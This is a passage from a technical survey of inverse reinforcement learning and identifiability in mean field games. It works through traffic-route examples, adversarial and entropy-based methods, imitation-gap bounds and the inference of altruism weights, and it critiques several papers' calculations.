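| Best response with an entropy bonus | 0.54 | 2.00 |

The worst error comes from assuming an entropy bonus when there isn't one. The observer then takes a three-to-one split as a sign that people strongly prefer B, when they are indifferent. If A had kept its original cost of 1, all three methods would give θ = 2 for both populations, because the travellers would split evenly.

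### The adversarial method

The algorithm, MF-AIRL, is a version of adversarial IRL that estimates the mean field from the demonstrations and holds it fixed. Its classifier gives the probability that an action came from the demonstrations as

exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)],

where π is the policy of a simulated agent and f is a score that the classifier learns. The simulated agent then learns to maximise f − log π, starting with the last step and working backwards. The two take turns until the classifier can't tell the actions apart.

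Chen and colleagues split f into a reward and a potential, which may both depend on the crowd:

f = r(s, a, μ) + g(s′, μ′) − g(s, μ).

They prove that adding a potential of this kind to the reward leaves the equilibria of an undiscounted game unchanged, and they include g to absorb any shaping. But as Kang showed for a single agent, f equals log π when training succeeds. Since r can depend on the action, r = log π with a constant g would also fit, at least if the policy changes over time only because the crowd does. The shaping can therefore remain in r even though g is there to absorb it.

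To show that other changes to the reward can alter an equilibrium, they use a version of the left-right game in which everyone starts in the centre and half go each way. They then charge people 1 for turning left and calculate that a quarter will still do so. But if a share p goes left, going left costs 1 + p and going right costs 1 − p, so in equilibrium nobody goes left. One quarter is the share that minimises the average cost, so they solved the planner's problem, the same mistake Yang and colleagues made. The researchers' conclusion still holds, because the equilibrium does change.

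A similar problem affects the theorem that links the equilibrium to maximum entropy IRL. It describes an entropy-regularised equilibrium as the policy and mean field, consistent with each other, that bring two distributions over trajectories as close together as possible. One is the distribution that the policy produces. The other is the distribution that maximum entropy IRL assumes, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. If everyone starts in the same state and actions have certain results, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

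max over π′ of J̃(μ, π′) − J̃(μ, π),

where J̃ is the return including the entropy bonus. This is the exploitability of π, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium, so the theorem holds. When chance plays a part, the divergence has a second term that depends on the crowd. The proof omits it as a constant, but a population might be able to reduce the total by moving away from equilibrium.

### How well it did

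Chen and colleagues reused the five games, this time with demonstrations from entropy-regularised equilibria. To score the rewards more directly, they also computed the best response to the true crowd under each learned reward and compared it with the demonstrated policy.

They trained each method on 100 trajectories and then changed the transition probabilities. The policy error was 0.24 for MF-AIRL and 0.78 for Mean Field IRL in the investment game, and 0.52 and 0.73 in the malware game. MF-AIRL's relative advantage was smaller in the virus game (1.48 and 1.55), rock-paper-scissors (6.11 and 6.56) and left-right (0.57 and 0.71). Population-level IRL did worst in the first three games but slightly better than Mean Field IRL in the last two.

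The researchers say that MF-AIRL performed best on every task, but Mean Field IRL's returns were closer to the demonstrators' in the investment and malware games. MF-AIRL's policy got higher returns than the demonstrators. This isn't a sign of success, because demonstrators with an entropy bonus give up some return in exchange for randomness, and an accurate model of them would do the same.

All these demonstrators had an entropy bonus of weight 1, which is what MF-AIRL assumes, so the researchers also tried weights of 0 and 0.1. Mean Field IRL had a slightly lower policy error in all five games when the weight was 0, but MF-AIRL had the lower error in all five when it was 0.1.

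This second comparison may be unreliable. At a weight of 0.1, the five policy errors reported for MF-AIRL, and their variation between runs, are the same to two decimal places as those the Mean Field IRL paper gives for its own method. The Mean Field IRL figures came from a different algorithm, with altered transition probabilities and a different scoring method. The match is too close to be chance, so at least one of the tables probably contains an error.

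### Settled populations

Both of these methods are for games that end after a known number of steps. Commuting has no obvious last day, and traffic may look much the same every morning. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, study stationary games, in which the mean field stays constant when everyone follows the equilibrium policy. They build on their earlier method for rewards that are a weighted sum of chosen features, such as travel time and tolls.

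Many policies may have the same average features as the observed one. The researchers choose the most random of them by solving the following problem:

- Maximise the discounted entropy of the policy, E[Σₜ γᵗ (−log π(aₜ | sₜ))].
- Keep the observed mean field μ_E stationary when everyone follows π.
- Make the expected discounted features equal to the observed ones.

This is the maximum causal entropy problem, where "causal" means that an action can depend only on what has happened so far. The version of maximum entropy IRL that assigns a probability to each whole trajectory doesn't extend easily to infinitely long ones.

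The solution is an equilibrium policy even though the observer doesn't know the feature weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same expected features have the same return, whatever the weights are. So if the observed policy is a best response to the crowd, the recovered one is too. The second condition ensures that the recovered policy also leaves the crowd unchanged.

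Anahtarci and colleagues turn the conditions into a reward with two parts, h(s, a, μ_E) for the features and a number λ(s) for each state. The algorithm repeatedly solves the softmax equations for the current reward with the crowd held fixed, calculates how often the resulting policy would produce each state and feature, and adjusts the reward according to the difference between the observed and predicted averages. Ziebart and colleagues' method for routes adjusts the reward by the same rule.

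The λ(s) term matters to an analyst who wants to reuse the reward, because it comes from the requirement that the crowd stay the same and may have nothing to do with what people want. If people follow a softmax policy and the features capture their reward, λ = 0 is a valid solution. But the policy is the best response to h and λ together, so h alone won't always reproduce it.

### What they prove

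In the earlier method, the problem is difficult when written in terms of policies, because an algorithm could get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The researchers rewrote it in terms of how often the agent takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. This makes the problem convex, so every local optimum is global. They also proved that gradient descent converges. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* adds that the objective is strongly convex in the feature weights, so only one set of weights minimises it. This uniqueness depends on the features the analyst chose.

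The kernel method allows a much wider range of rewards. A kernel k(z, zᵢ) measures how similar two situations are, where a situation consists of a state, an action and a mean field. The reward is a weighted sum of similarities to reference situations:

r(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ).

Such a reward can represent preferences that a few fixed features can't. For example, drivers might prefer the motorway from one junction and avoid it from another. Anahtarci and colleagues tested the method on a traffic game in which preferences reverse from state to state. The recovered policy had less than a tenth of the error of one recovered using a linear reward with about as many parameters.

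They prove that any point at which the slope of their objective is zero solves the original problem, and that gradient ascent will approach such a point if its steps are small enough. But the steps may have to be very small. The bound on how fast the slope can change is

K²/(1 − γ)² × [2γ/(1 − γ) + 1],

where K is at least 1. With γ = 0.9, this is at least 1,900, and with γ = 0.99 it is almost 2 million. Safe step sizes are of the order of one divided by this number. An analyst can try larger steps, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

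The theorem also doesn't guarantee that such a point exists. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so if one of the features counts trips on a terrible road that nobody takes, no finite weight will bring the predicted number of trips to zero. This can easily happen if the observed population is in an exact equilibrium.

The researchers show that this log-likelihood approach can't be used for games with a last step and a changing crowd. They minimise a convex objective instead and again prove convergence.

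A wider class of rewards makes the policy easier to fit but the reward harder to identify, because the class contains more shaped rewards that fit equally well. The guarantees are about recovering an equilibrium policy, not the reward people actually have, and the traffic experiment measured only the policy.

### Without discounting

The average-reward paper, from June 2026, covers agents who care about their long-run average reward, so a delay next year matters as much to them as one today. It extends the linear and kernel methods.

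Discounting ensures that each round of the softmax equations shrinks the error in the values. Without it, errors may not shrink, and adding a constant to every value makes no difference. The researchers get around this by using the transition probabilities that all actions share. Suppose that, whatever an agent does, she has at least a 10% chance of ending up in each of two particular states. Subtracting this shared 20% leaves transition weights that add up to 0.8, and this total acts like a discount factor.

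They also assume that under every policy the population eventually settles into a single long-run distribution, wherever it starts. The two-town example violates this assumption, because if everyone always stays in their own town, the long-run shares equal the initial shares.

With these assumptions, the researchers prove that gradient methods with a constant step size converge for both kinds of reward. In simulations of a malware game and a model of consumer choice, the recovered policies were close to the demonstrated ones. As in the discounted case, this closeness is evidence that the method can imitate a population, but only indirect evidence about the reward.

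### What the observer has to record

All these methods were designed for trajectories, but none of them needs to follow anyone for long.

| Method | What it uses from the data | How people are assumed to choose | What the observer needs to know about transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Field IRL | State-action shares at each step | Exact best responses | The probabilities, or a simulator |
| MF-AIRL | Shares of each state, action and next state at each step | Best responses with an entropy bonus | A simulator |
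| Maximum causal entropy, linear or kernel | Long-run state shares and expected discounted features | Best responses in a stationary equilibrium | The probabilities |
| Average-reward version | Long-run state shares and average features | Best responses in a stationary equilibrium | The probabilities, with one long-run distribution for every policy |

For a settled population, the expected discounted features are the average features divided by 1 − γ, so the observer doesn't need to know the order of events. Both Anahtarci and colleagues and the average-reward paper treat these averages and the mean field as known exactly. Anahtarci and colleagues leave for future work how much data it takes to estimate them well enough.

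A transport agency could therefore supply the data for Mean Field IRL without tracking any driver. It would have to publish how many drivers turned each way at each junction and time of day, with separate counts for each destination if destination affects their choices. Counts of the cars on each road would not usually be enough.

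## Can the crowd's effect on the reward be recovered?

The methods that infer individual rewards hold the crowd fixed at the mean field the observer recorded. If the population stays at one equilibrium, the observer learns about r(s, a, μ) only at that value of μ. In the two-route example, an even split is an equilibrium if route B costs 2x, but also if B costs 1 however busy it is. Any cost curve for B that equals 1 at x = 1/2 fits the data perfectly.

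The curves lead to different predictions once conditions change. If route A's cost rises to 1.2, a fixed cost of 1 on B implies that everyone will take B, while a cost of 2x implies that 60% will.

More data from the same equilibrium doesn't help. The method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, for example, matches average features only at the observed mean field. An analyst might include one feature for being on B and another for the traffic there. But if the traffic is always 1/2, the second feature is always half the first, so she can raise one weight and lower the other to compensate without changing the fit.

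Randomness in people's choices makes the two explanations harder to separate, even after a change. If travellers have an entropy bonus of weight 1 and A's cost rises to 1.2, 55% will take B under the fixed-cost explanation and 53% under the crowding explanation. The observer would need several thousand trips to tell the two explanations apart.

### Moving the crowd

Changing the cost of A is a good way to learn about B. Selfish travellers fill B until the two roads cost the same, so if x = 0.6 when A costs 1.2, B must also cost 1.2 at x = 0.6. Raising A's cost to 1.4 moves x to 0.7 and shows that B costs 1.4 there. The observer can trace out B's cost curve, but only for levels of traffic that occur. Once A costs more than 2, everyone takes B, and further increases reveal nothing more about it.

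She also has to be sure that the change didn't affect B directly. Suppose the cause was a rise in fuel prices that added 0.2 to the cost of A and, unknown to her, 0.1 to the cost of B. Travellers now settle at 55% on B. She attributes the whole 0.2 rise in B's cost to the 0.05 rise in its share of traffic, so she estimates crowding to be twice as costly as it is.

A different starting distribution can help too, though selfish travellers may undo the change. If 30% of traffic is lorries that must use B, the other travellers adjust until half the traffic is on B again. If lorries make up 60%, all the others take A, and the observer learns only that B costs at least 1 at that level of traffic.

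She learns more if the others have an entropy bonus. When lorries make up 60% of the traffic, about 38% of the others still take B, which brings B's share to 75%. Their log-odds of choosing B are −0.5, so B must cost 1.5, which is 0.5 more than A. If B had a fixed cost of 1, half of the others would have taken it.

A third source of variation is a game with several equilibria. Suppose people choose between two bars and like company, so that the log-odds of choosing the first bar are 3(2x − 1), where x is its share of customers. The town has equilibria with 7%, 50% and 93% of people at the first bar. An observer who sees 93% there can't tell whether people like company or just prefer that bar. If she also finds a similar town with 7% there, and assumes that people in both towns have the same tastes, a preference for the first bar alone can't explain both towns.

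Some effects of the crowd stay hidden however much the observer varies the traffic. For example, selfish travellers ignore smog that everyone breathes whichever road they take, so their choices don't reveal it. If traffic on B produces smog that adds x to everyone's cost, the average cost becomes 1 + 2x², so a planner would send nobody to B.

### The reflection problem

Economists have the same difficulty when they study neighbourhoods and schools. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991; published version 1993), Manski considers whether people are more likely to do something when it is common in their group. He called the difficulty the reflection problem.

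Take the number of car trips y that a household makes each week. It may depend on how many cars the household has, z, on the neighbourhood's average number of cars, z̄, and on how much the neighbours drive, m:

y = c + az + dz̄ + bm.

Averaging over the neighbourhood gives

m = [c + (a + d)z̄]/(1 − b).

The neighbours' driving is therefore an exact linear function of their car ownership. Substituting it into the first equation leaves

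y = c/(1 − b) + az + [(ab + d)/(1 − b)]z̄.

An analyst can estimate the coefficient on z̄ but can't divide it between b and d. Suppose she finds that one more car in the household adds one trip a week, and that one more car per household in the neighbourhood adds another trip. This may be because people copy their neighbours (b = 1/2, d = 0) or because neighbourhoods with many cars have poor bus services (b = 0, d = 1).

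The two explanations have different consequences for policy. Suppose a subsidy directly persuades every household to give up one trip. Driving falls by two trips per household under the first explanation, because each household also responds to its neighbours driving less, but by only one under the second.

Manski found that the effect of the group's behaviour can be impossible to identify even when the analyst knows who belongs to which group. If car ownership is unrelated to where people live, every neighbourhood has the same average, so the analyst has nothing to compare. If everyone in a neighbourhood has the same number of cars, the analyst can't separate the effect of a household's own cars from the effect of its neighbours' cars.

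Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the problem arises only in models with a single reference group, and disappears once people can also respond to other groups. For example, if car ownership in the next district affects my neighbours' driving but affects mine only through them, it could serve the same purpose as a change in the cost of route A.

Brock and Durlauf showed in 2001 that the problem is also less severe when people choose between options rather than choosing an amount. The share of people who choose an option must stay between 0 and 1, so it can't keep rising in a straight line as conditions change. Suppose an observer compares towns in which route A is hillier than route B by an amount h, without knowing how much travellers mind hills. The table gives the share of travellers on B under two explanations, both with an entropy bonus of weight 1.

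| Extra hills on A (h) | A costs 1 + h, B costs 2x | A costs 1 + 2h/3, B costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 93.5% |

Near an even split, the observer can't distinguish crowding from a milder dislike of hills. The two explanations make noticeably different predictions only when the towns differ a lot, and even then the gap is about two percentage points. Telling them apart also depends on the softmax formula being right. If the hidden factors in people's choices follow a different distribution, the curve bends differently, and the observer could mistake that bend for an effect of the crowd.

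### Recovering costs in continuous time

Mathematicians have studied when one can recover the costs in mean field games where people move continuously through space. Let m(x, t) be the density of people at position x and time t, and let u(x, t) be the lowest total cost that a person there can expect from then on. Liu, Mou and Zhang (2022), in *Inverse problems for mean field games*, use the equations

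−∂ₜu − Δu + ½|∇u|² = F(x, t, m),

∂ₜm − Δm − div(m∇u) = 0.

The first equation runs backwards from the end of the game, as in backward induction. F is the running cost of being at x when the density there is m, and a final cost G determines u at the final time T. The second equation describes how the population moves forwards in time. People drift in the direction in which u falls fastest, but they also move randomly.

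Liu and colleagues prove that an observer who knows F can recover G, and that she can recover both if F doesn't change over time. Either way, she must measure u(x, 0), the total cost a person starting at x expects, for every smooth starting distribution. Their example is a customer who sees what companies charge for a product and wants to work out what it costs to make. In IRL, the observer instead sees what people do and doesn't know what it costs them.

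The proof starts with a population of tiny size ε. To first order in ε, the change in u(x, 0) shows how fast costs rise as the first few people arrive. The second-order change shows how that rate changes, and so on. Liu and colleagues assume that costs are analytic in the density, meaning that a power series determines them everywhere, so the observer can work out the cost of a dense crowd from measurements in an almost empty space. Few people would trust this extrapolation for traffic, because a road can flow freely until it suddenly jams.

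They also assume that an empty place costs nothing, or F(x, t, 0) = 0. This rules out a fixed cost on route B, which was the alternative that the observer couldn't exclude. To show that uniqueness can fail without the assumption, they set the final cost to zero and compare these two running costs:

F₁ = x(T − 2t) + ½t²(T − t)²,

F₂ = 2x(T − 2t) + 2t²(T − t)².

In each, the part that depends on position is a charge during the first half of the game and an equal refund during the second. The total cost from the start is zero in both games, for every position and every starting distribution. (A companion example for the final cost doesn't work, because its two solutions require different running costs.)

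Later theorems change what the observer measures but still require a lot of variation. *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games* (2025) recovers the running cost and a coefficient for how easily people can move, provided the observer has measurements for every combination of starting distribution and final cost in a broad class. *Decoding a mean field game by the Cauchy data* (2024) uses the density and its slope at the edge of a region, so the observer doesn't need to see inside it. It recovers how the running cost depends on the crowd, but notes that such data can't reveal a source term, a part of the equation that doesn't depend on the crowd.

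Liao and Lü (2024), in *On Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, study how much measurement errors matter when random shocks hit the whole population. They prove that the density at the end of the game determines the game's solution, and that small errors in the density cause only limited errors in the solution. Knowing the solution isn't the same as knowing the cost function at other densities, and they treat recovering an unknown source term as a separate problem.

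### Fitting a game to one population

An analyst with data on one population can't meet the conditions of these theorems but can still look for a game that fits the data. *A mean field game inverse problem* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs how people at different places affect one another, along with the cost of moving in different directions. It uses both the density and the velocity of the crowd, the continuous counterpart of knowing the moves between towns as well as the number of people in each. The method worked in simulations even with some noise in the measurements.

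*Learning Surrogate Potential Mean Field Games via Gaussian Processes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) needs only noisy readings of the density at some places and of the environment at others. It fills the gaps with Gaussian processes, which favour smooth functions. For each guess at the unknown costs, its more general method computes the equilibrium, then adjusts the guess to bring the equilibrium closer to the data. This method requires a potential game, such as selfish routing, in which computing an equilibrium means minimising a single objective.

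Their simplest tests show why one population isn't enough. Nobody gains by moving in these games, so the crowding cost f plus the fixed cost V of each place must be equal everywhere:

f(m(x)) + V(x) = constant.

This is the two-route condition with a continuous range of places instead of two roads. An observer who knows only the density m can choose any increasing f and then choose V to make the equation hold.

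Zhang and colleagues first assumed that they knew f. From 39 readings of the density and 36 of V, they reconstructed both functions well over a grid of 2,500 points. They then assumed only that f was a power of the density, and with 100 readings of each function they recovered the true exponent of 3 almost exactly. When they assumed only that the total crowding cost was convex, and used 625 readings of each function, the fitted game reproduced the density closely, but its crowding cost was wrong.

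They attribute this to the weaker assumptions, since different combinations of f and V can produce the same crowd. Part of the mismatch may be harmless, though. When the observer knows both m and V, the equation determines f up to a constant, and adding a constant to f doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

In a harder test, they again assumed that the crowding cost was a power of the density, but they also had to infer the cost of moving in different directions. They recovered the crowding cost well, but estimated some of the movement coefficients at about 0.65 when the true value was 1. The fitted game again matched the density.

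Zhang and colleagues call such a game a surrogate and suggest using it for forecasting and scenario analysis. This is reasonable if the crowd in the scenario stays close to what the analyst has already seen. But a surrogate with a fixed cost of 1 on route B also fits perfectly, and it predicts that everyone will take B when only 60% will.

### Imitating an equilibrium

Someone who only wants to reproduce a population's behaviour may not need to know how rewards depend on the crowd. Ramponi and colleagues ask how well a policy copied from an equilibrium performs when the whole population adopts it. They measure this by the Nash imitation gap, which is the exploitability of the copied policy π_A:

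max over π of J(μ_A, π) − J(μ_A, π_A).

Here μ_A is the mean field that results when everyone follows π_A. The gap is zero if the copied policy is an equilibrium. In the two-route example, if the imitators put 52% of the traffic on B instead of 50%, B costs 1.04 and a traveller could save about 0.02 by always taking A.

An imitator can't calculate the gap without knowing the reward, so Ramponi and colleagues bound it using three errors that she can estimate or try to reduce:

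- The action error compares the imitator's action probabilities with the experts' in the states that experts visit.
- The lone-imitator error compares how often the two take each action in each state when a single imitator joins a crowd of experts.
- The whole-population error makes the same comparison when everyone imitates.

Each error is the largest at any step, and the gap is at most that error multiplied by the factor in the table. H is the number of steps, R is the largest absolute reward when the crowd behaves like the experts, and L_r and L_P measure how strongly rewards and transitions depend on the crowd.

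| Error | Crowd affects only rewards | Crowd also affects transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Action | H²(R + 2L_r) | H²R + 2(1 + L_P)ᴴ(R + L_r)/L_P² |
| Lone imitator | H(R + 2L_r) | HR + 2(1 + L_P)ᴴ(R + L_r)/L_P |
| Whole population | H(R + 2L_r) | H(R + 2L_r) + 3L_P R H² |

If the crowd affects only rewards, the bounds grow with the square of the horizon or in proportion to it, as they do for a single agent. The exponential terms appear when the crowd also affects transitions. An imitator's mistakes then put some people in the wrong states, and their presence changes where everybody else goes. If the mean field is off by D at one step and the action error is ε, the error at the next step can be as large as

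(1 + L_P)D + ε.

Repeating this H times produces the factor (1 + L_P)ᴴ. The whole-population error already includes these knock-on effects, so its bound doesn't have to allow for them separately.

With R = L_r = 1, L_P = 0.1 and 50 steps, the factors in the last column are about 49,500, 4,700 and 900. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no gap can exceed 100, so the first bound is useful only if the action error is below about 0.002.

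To reduce the whole-population error, Ramponi and colleagues propose solving

min over π of max over f of [J_f(μ_E, π_E) − J_f(μ_π, π)],

where μ_π is the mean field that π produces and J_f is the return under an artificial reward f. The imitator looks for a policy whose crowd no choice of f can distinguish from the experts' crowd. Improving π for a given f is the planner's problem, known as mean field control, because changing π also changes μ_π. Yang and colleagues were wrong to treat a selfish population as a planner, but here the planner's problem is only a way of reproducing the crowd and implies nothing about what its members want.

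Ramponi and colleagues didn't turn the proposal into a working algorithm. They weren't sure that the minimum and maximum could be exchanged, as some adversarial methods require. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) likewise says that they left open how to minimise the gap in practice.

### The attractor game

They illustrated the bounds with their game of a good state and an inescapable bad one, in which the experts all stay in the good state. Being in the bad state costs 1 per step, and someone who tries to stay out of it falls in with probability Lμ, where μ is the share of people already there, or with certainty if Lμ exceeds 1. An imitator deliberately moves to the bad state with probability p at each step, so if everyone imitates,

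μₙ₊₁ = μₙ + (1 − μₙ)[p + (1 − p) min(1, Lμₙ)].

With p = 1%, L = 1 and 50 steps, a single imitator among experts has about a 10% chance of being in the bad state after ten steps, and loses 10.5 on average over the game. If everyone imitates, the share in the bad state roughly doubles at each step at first, almost everyone is there after ten steps, and the average loss over the game is 43.6.

The action error is only 0.02 on a scale that goes up to 2. The lone-imitator error is 0.79 and the whole-population error is 2, so only the last fully reflects the collapse. Ramponi and colleagues varied L from 0.01 to 2 and the horizon from 3 to 100 steps, and found that the whole-population error was always the best indicator of the loss.

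However, they call this loss the Nash imitation gap, which doesn't fit their own definition. The gap compares an imitator with someone who makes the best choices in the same crowd. When everyone else is falling into the bad state, even a person who always tries to stay in the good one soon falls in too, so she does only 0.19 better than the imitators over 50 steps.

If L is zero, so that the crowd has no effect, a person who always tries to stay never falls in, and the gap is 10.5. Making transitions depend on the crowd raises the population's loss from 10.5 to 43.6 but cuts the gap from 10.5 to 0.19. The theorems don't depend on this experiment, which confirms that small errors can grow exponentially in a crowd but doesn't show that the Nash imitation gap grows with them. The experiment also shows that a small gap doesn't guarantee good imitation, since the imitators have nearly reached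 an equilibrium, but a very bad one.

The theorems also don't establish that imitation must be this hard, because they give only upper bounds. Ramponi and colleagues knew of no lower bounds for mean field games. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves one for Markov games, which have a fixed set of players who all affect a shared state. Even when the imitators visit every state exactly as often as the experts do, one player's possible gain from deviating can grow in proportion to the horizon. In a mean field game, however, Ramponi and colleagues' bounds imply that the gap is zero when the whole-population error is zero. So the Markov game result doesn't settle whether the exponential bounds are as tight as possible.

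### What imitation can leave out

Ramponi and colleagues point out that earlier adversarial methods learned a reward that depends on the crowd when they didn't need one. At an equilibrium, the mean field at each step is fixed, so an imitator can replace r(s, a, μₙ) with a separate reward fₙ(s, a) for each step n without loss, as long as the population keeps behaving the same way. This is also easier in practice, because a neural network that takes a whole distribution as input has far more to learn.

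The replacement fails when predicting what happens under new conditions. For the two routes, fₙ assigns each road a cost of 1, so it can't be used to work out what B would cost with 60% of the traffic. Ramponi and colleagues leave recovering rewards to future work and say it may need a different approach.

### Crowds hit by shocks

Imitators also need to know how people respond to the crowd if the crowd changes unpredictably. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) studies populations hit by random shocks that affect many people at once. The experts' policy becomes π(a | s, μ), because the best action depends on how the population is distributed after the latest shock.

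They extend Ramponi and colleagues' upper bounds to such policies. The exponential factor for the action error becomes (1 + L_P + L_E)ᴴ, where L_E measures how strongly the policy responds to the crowd. The bound for the whole-population error is again quadratic. A lone imitator among experts is safer, because she loses at most H²R times the action error, however strongly rewards and transitions depend on the crowd.

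Lambrecht and Laurière tested the idea in three simulated games. In the first, people choose between two places and dislike crowds, but a shock sometimes overrides their choices. In the second, holidaymakers want to be near a beach bar until more than 10% of the population is there. The third has two nightclubs, and people like to gather. For each game, they trained one policy that could see the mean field and one that couldn't, using 25 combinations of settings with five runs each.

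The policy that took the crowd as input imitated the experts better throughout, although in the nightclub game its advantage in matching their rewards was less clear. The other policy learned roughly the experts' average behaviour and couldn't react when the bar filled up, so the direction of the result is unsurprising.

Lambrecht and Laurière recover policies, not rewards, but their setting offers the variation that a single equilibrium lacks. If the experts had an entropy bonus, an observer who learned π(a | s, μ) could apply the inversion formula at each mean field that the shocks produced:

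r(s, a, μ) = τ log π(a | s, μ) + v(s, μ) − γE[v(s′, μ′)].

The unknown v now depends on the crowd, so potential shaping remains. She would still need something like a reference action whose reward she knew at every μ. The known cost of A served this purpose in the lorry example.

The shocks also have to move people around without entering the reward directly, as in Lambrecht and Laurière's model. A closed bridge that sends extra lorries on to route B meets this condition, but heavy rain doesn't, because it changes how many people take B and also directly slows the road for each of them.

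## Can an observer tell whether the population is cooperating?

Population-level IRL assumes everyone is fully cooperative, and individual-level IRL assumes everyone is selfish. In the two-route example, choosing the wrong assumption changes the inferred cost of crowding by a factor of two, so the observer would like to tell from the data which one holds. People may be somewhere between the two. Let w be the altruism weight, the share of a traveller's effect on others that she counts as her own. It is 0 for a selfish traveller and 1 for a fully cooperative one.

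Route A costs 1 and route B costs θx. Each person who joins B also costs the others a total of θx, so she acts as if B cost her θx + wθx. Travellers keep joining B until

(1 + w)θx = 1.

If half of the travellers take B, then (1 + w)θ = 2. Selfish travellers with θ = 2 fit this equation, and so do half-altruistic ones with θ = 4/3 and fully cooperative ones with θ = 1. Changing A's cost doesn't distinguish these cases, because it changes only the right-hand side of the equation.

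### Measuring the delay

An observer could tell the two cases apart by timing the trips. If θ is 2, a trip on B takes as long as a trip on A. If θ is 1, it takes half as long, and the people who stay on A are giving up a quicker journey to spare others. If B also has a fixed delay, the observer has to time it at more than one level of traffic, because an altruist responds to the delay she adds, which depends on how steeply delay rises with traffic.

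This works only if people care only about time. Suppose selfish travellers take time x to drive along B, and the stress from the number of cars there is as bad for them as another x of travel time. Half of them take B, and the observer measures it to be twice as fast as A. The observer would conclude that w is 1, even though the travellers are selfish and just dislike traffic.

She can detect the mistake by changing both roads at once. Suppose roadworks add a delay of 0.5x to B while a diversion adds 0.25 to A. At x = 1/2, both roads get worse by 0.25, so selfish travellers have no reason to move, stressed or not. Fully cooperative travellers with θ = 1 now settle where 2 × 1.5x = 1.25, which puts only 42% of them on B. They move because the roadworks have made each car on B more of a nuisance to the others. The observer needs to know how much delay the roadworks added, but not how long B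 took before. (The roadworks alone would be enough if she knew that B's cost was proportional to its traffic.)

### A game with partial altruism

Dayanıklı and Laurière (2024), in *How can the tragedy of the commons be prevented?*, introduced mean field games in which everyone is partly altruistic. They wanted to explain why people often avoid overusing a shared resource, even though each would gain by taking more. They also studied populations in which some members cooperate fully and the rest not at all. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025) adds the resource, whose stock changes with the population's actions.

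Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, ask whether a regulator can infer the altruism weight from behaviour. In their model, a person's state X is the wealth she has gained from the common resource. She chooses an action a, and her state changes by

dX = (b₁a + b₂X) dt + σ dW,

where dW is random noise. Between time 0 and time T, she minimises the expected total of

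½[c₁a² + c₂X² + c₃((1 − w)m + wm′)²].

Here c₁ is her labour cost, and the other two terms are charges set by the regulator. The population's average state is m, which she takes as given, and m′ is what that average would be if everyone adopted her policy. In the paper, the researchers use λ = 1 − w instead of w and call it the altruism parameter, even though λ = 1 means selfish.

For a selfish person, the last term contains only m, which she can't influence, so she ignores the charge, as selfish travellers ignore smog. A charge on the average therefore changes behaviour only to the extent that people are altruistic, which gives the regulator a reason to find out w. He knows b₁, b₂, c₂ and c₃, but not c₁ or w.

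### Slope and intercept

In equilibrium, each person's action is a linear function of her state, a = k(t)X + h(t). The slope is k = −2b₁r/c₁ and the intercept is h = −b₁q/c₁, where r and q are zero at time T and satisfy

−dr/dt = −(2b₁²/c₁)r² + 2b₂r + c₂/2,

−dq/dt = −(2b₁²/c₁)rq + b₂q + c₃wm.

The equation for r doesn't contain w or c₃. The regulator knows everything in it except the labour cost, so the slope reveals the labour cost. People whose labour is expensive respond less to their own state. Once he knows c₁, the only unknown in the second equation is w, and the intercept reveals it:

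w = −c₁h(t) / [b₁c₃I(t)].

I(t) adds up the population's average state from time t to the end, weighting each moment by how much a change in X at time t still matters then. The formula printed in Theorem 3 of the paper starts the sum at time 0, but the proof's conditions and the algorithm both start it at t. The theorem requires I(t) to be non-zero. If the average state is always zero, an altruist has no crowd effect to respond to, and the intercept is zero whatever w is.

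Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi remark that their problem avoids the ambiguity common in IRL, probably because of the structure they assumed. The equations support this. The altruism weight affects behaviour only through the product c₃w, so a regulator who didn't know c₃ couldn't distinguish w = 0.1 and c₃ = 1 from w = 1 and c₃ = 0.1. Doubling every cost coefficient wouldn't change behaviour either. The data determine two ratios, c₁/c₂ and c₃w/c₁, and the regulator can work out c₁ and w from them because he set c₂ and c₃.

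The assumed structure at least makes the model refutable. The slope must follow one of a narrow family of curves over time, one for each labour cost, and the intercept must imply the same w at every moment.

### The simulation

The regulator's procedure is simple:

1. Record every agent's state and action at regular intervals.
2. At each recorded time, fit a straight line to the actions and states to find k and h.
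3. Average the states to estimate m.
4. Find the labour cost that would produce the slope seen at one chosen time.
5. Use this cost and the intercept at that time to calculate w.
6. Repeat for several rounds of observation and average the results.

The researchers simulated 100 agents over 1,000 time steps, with T = 1, b₂ = 0.5 and the other known coefficients equal to 1. The true altruism weight w was 0.1 and the true labour cost was 1. They used up to 50 rounds and read the line at the midpoint of the game. The estimates of w were close to 0.1 whether or not the regulator knew the labour cost, and the estimated labour cost was wrong by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

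This accuracy arises because the simulated actions are exact linear functions of the state, so any two agents in different states are enough to determine the line exactly. The main sampling error comes from using 100 agents to estimate the average state.

Real records of actions would contain errors, which would make weak altruism hard to detect. With these settings, the slope at the midpoint is −0.59 and the average action is −0.26, but the intercept is only −0.021. If each recorded action had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the intercept estimated from one round would have a standard error of about 0.04, twice the size of the intercept. After 50 rounds, the standard error would still be about a quarter of the intercept.

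### What the average would reveal

The regulator in this model sees individual states and actions. Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi leave aggregate observations to future work, but their equations already give part of the answer. Combining the equations for r, q and m shows that the path of the average depends on the two unknowns only through

(c₂ + c₃w)/c₁.

In the simulation, c₂ and c₃ are both 1, so this is (1 + w)/c₁. The ambiguity is the same as for the two routes, with 1/c₁ in place of θ. The three populations in the table have the same average state and average action at every moment.

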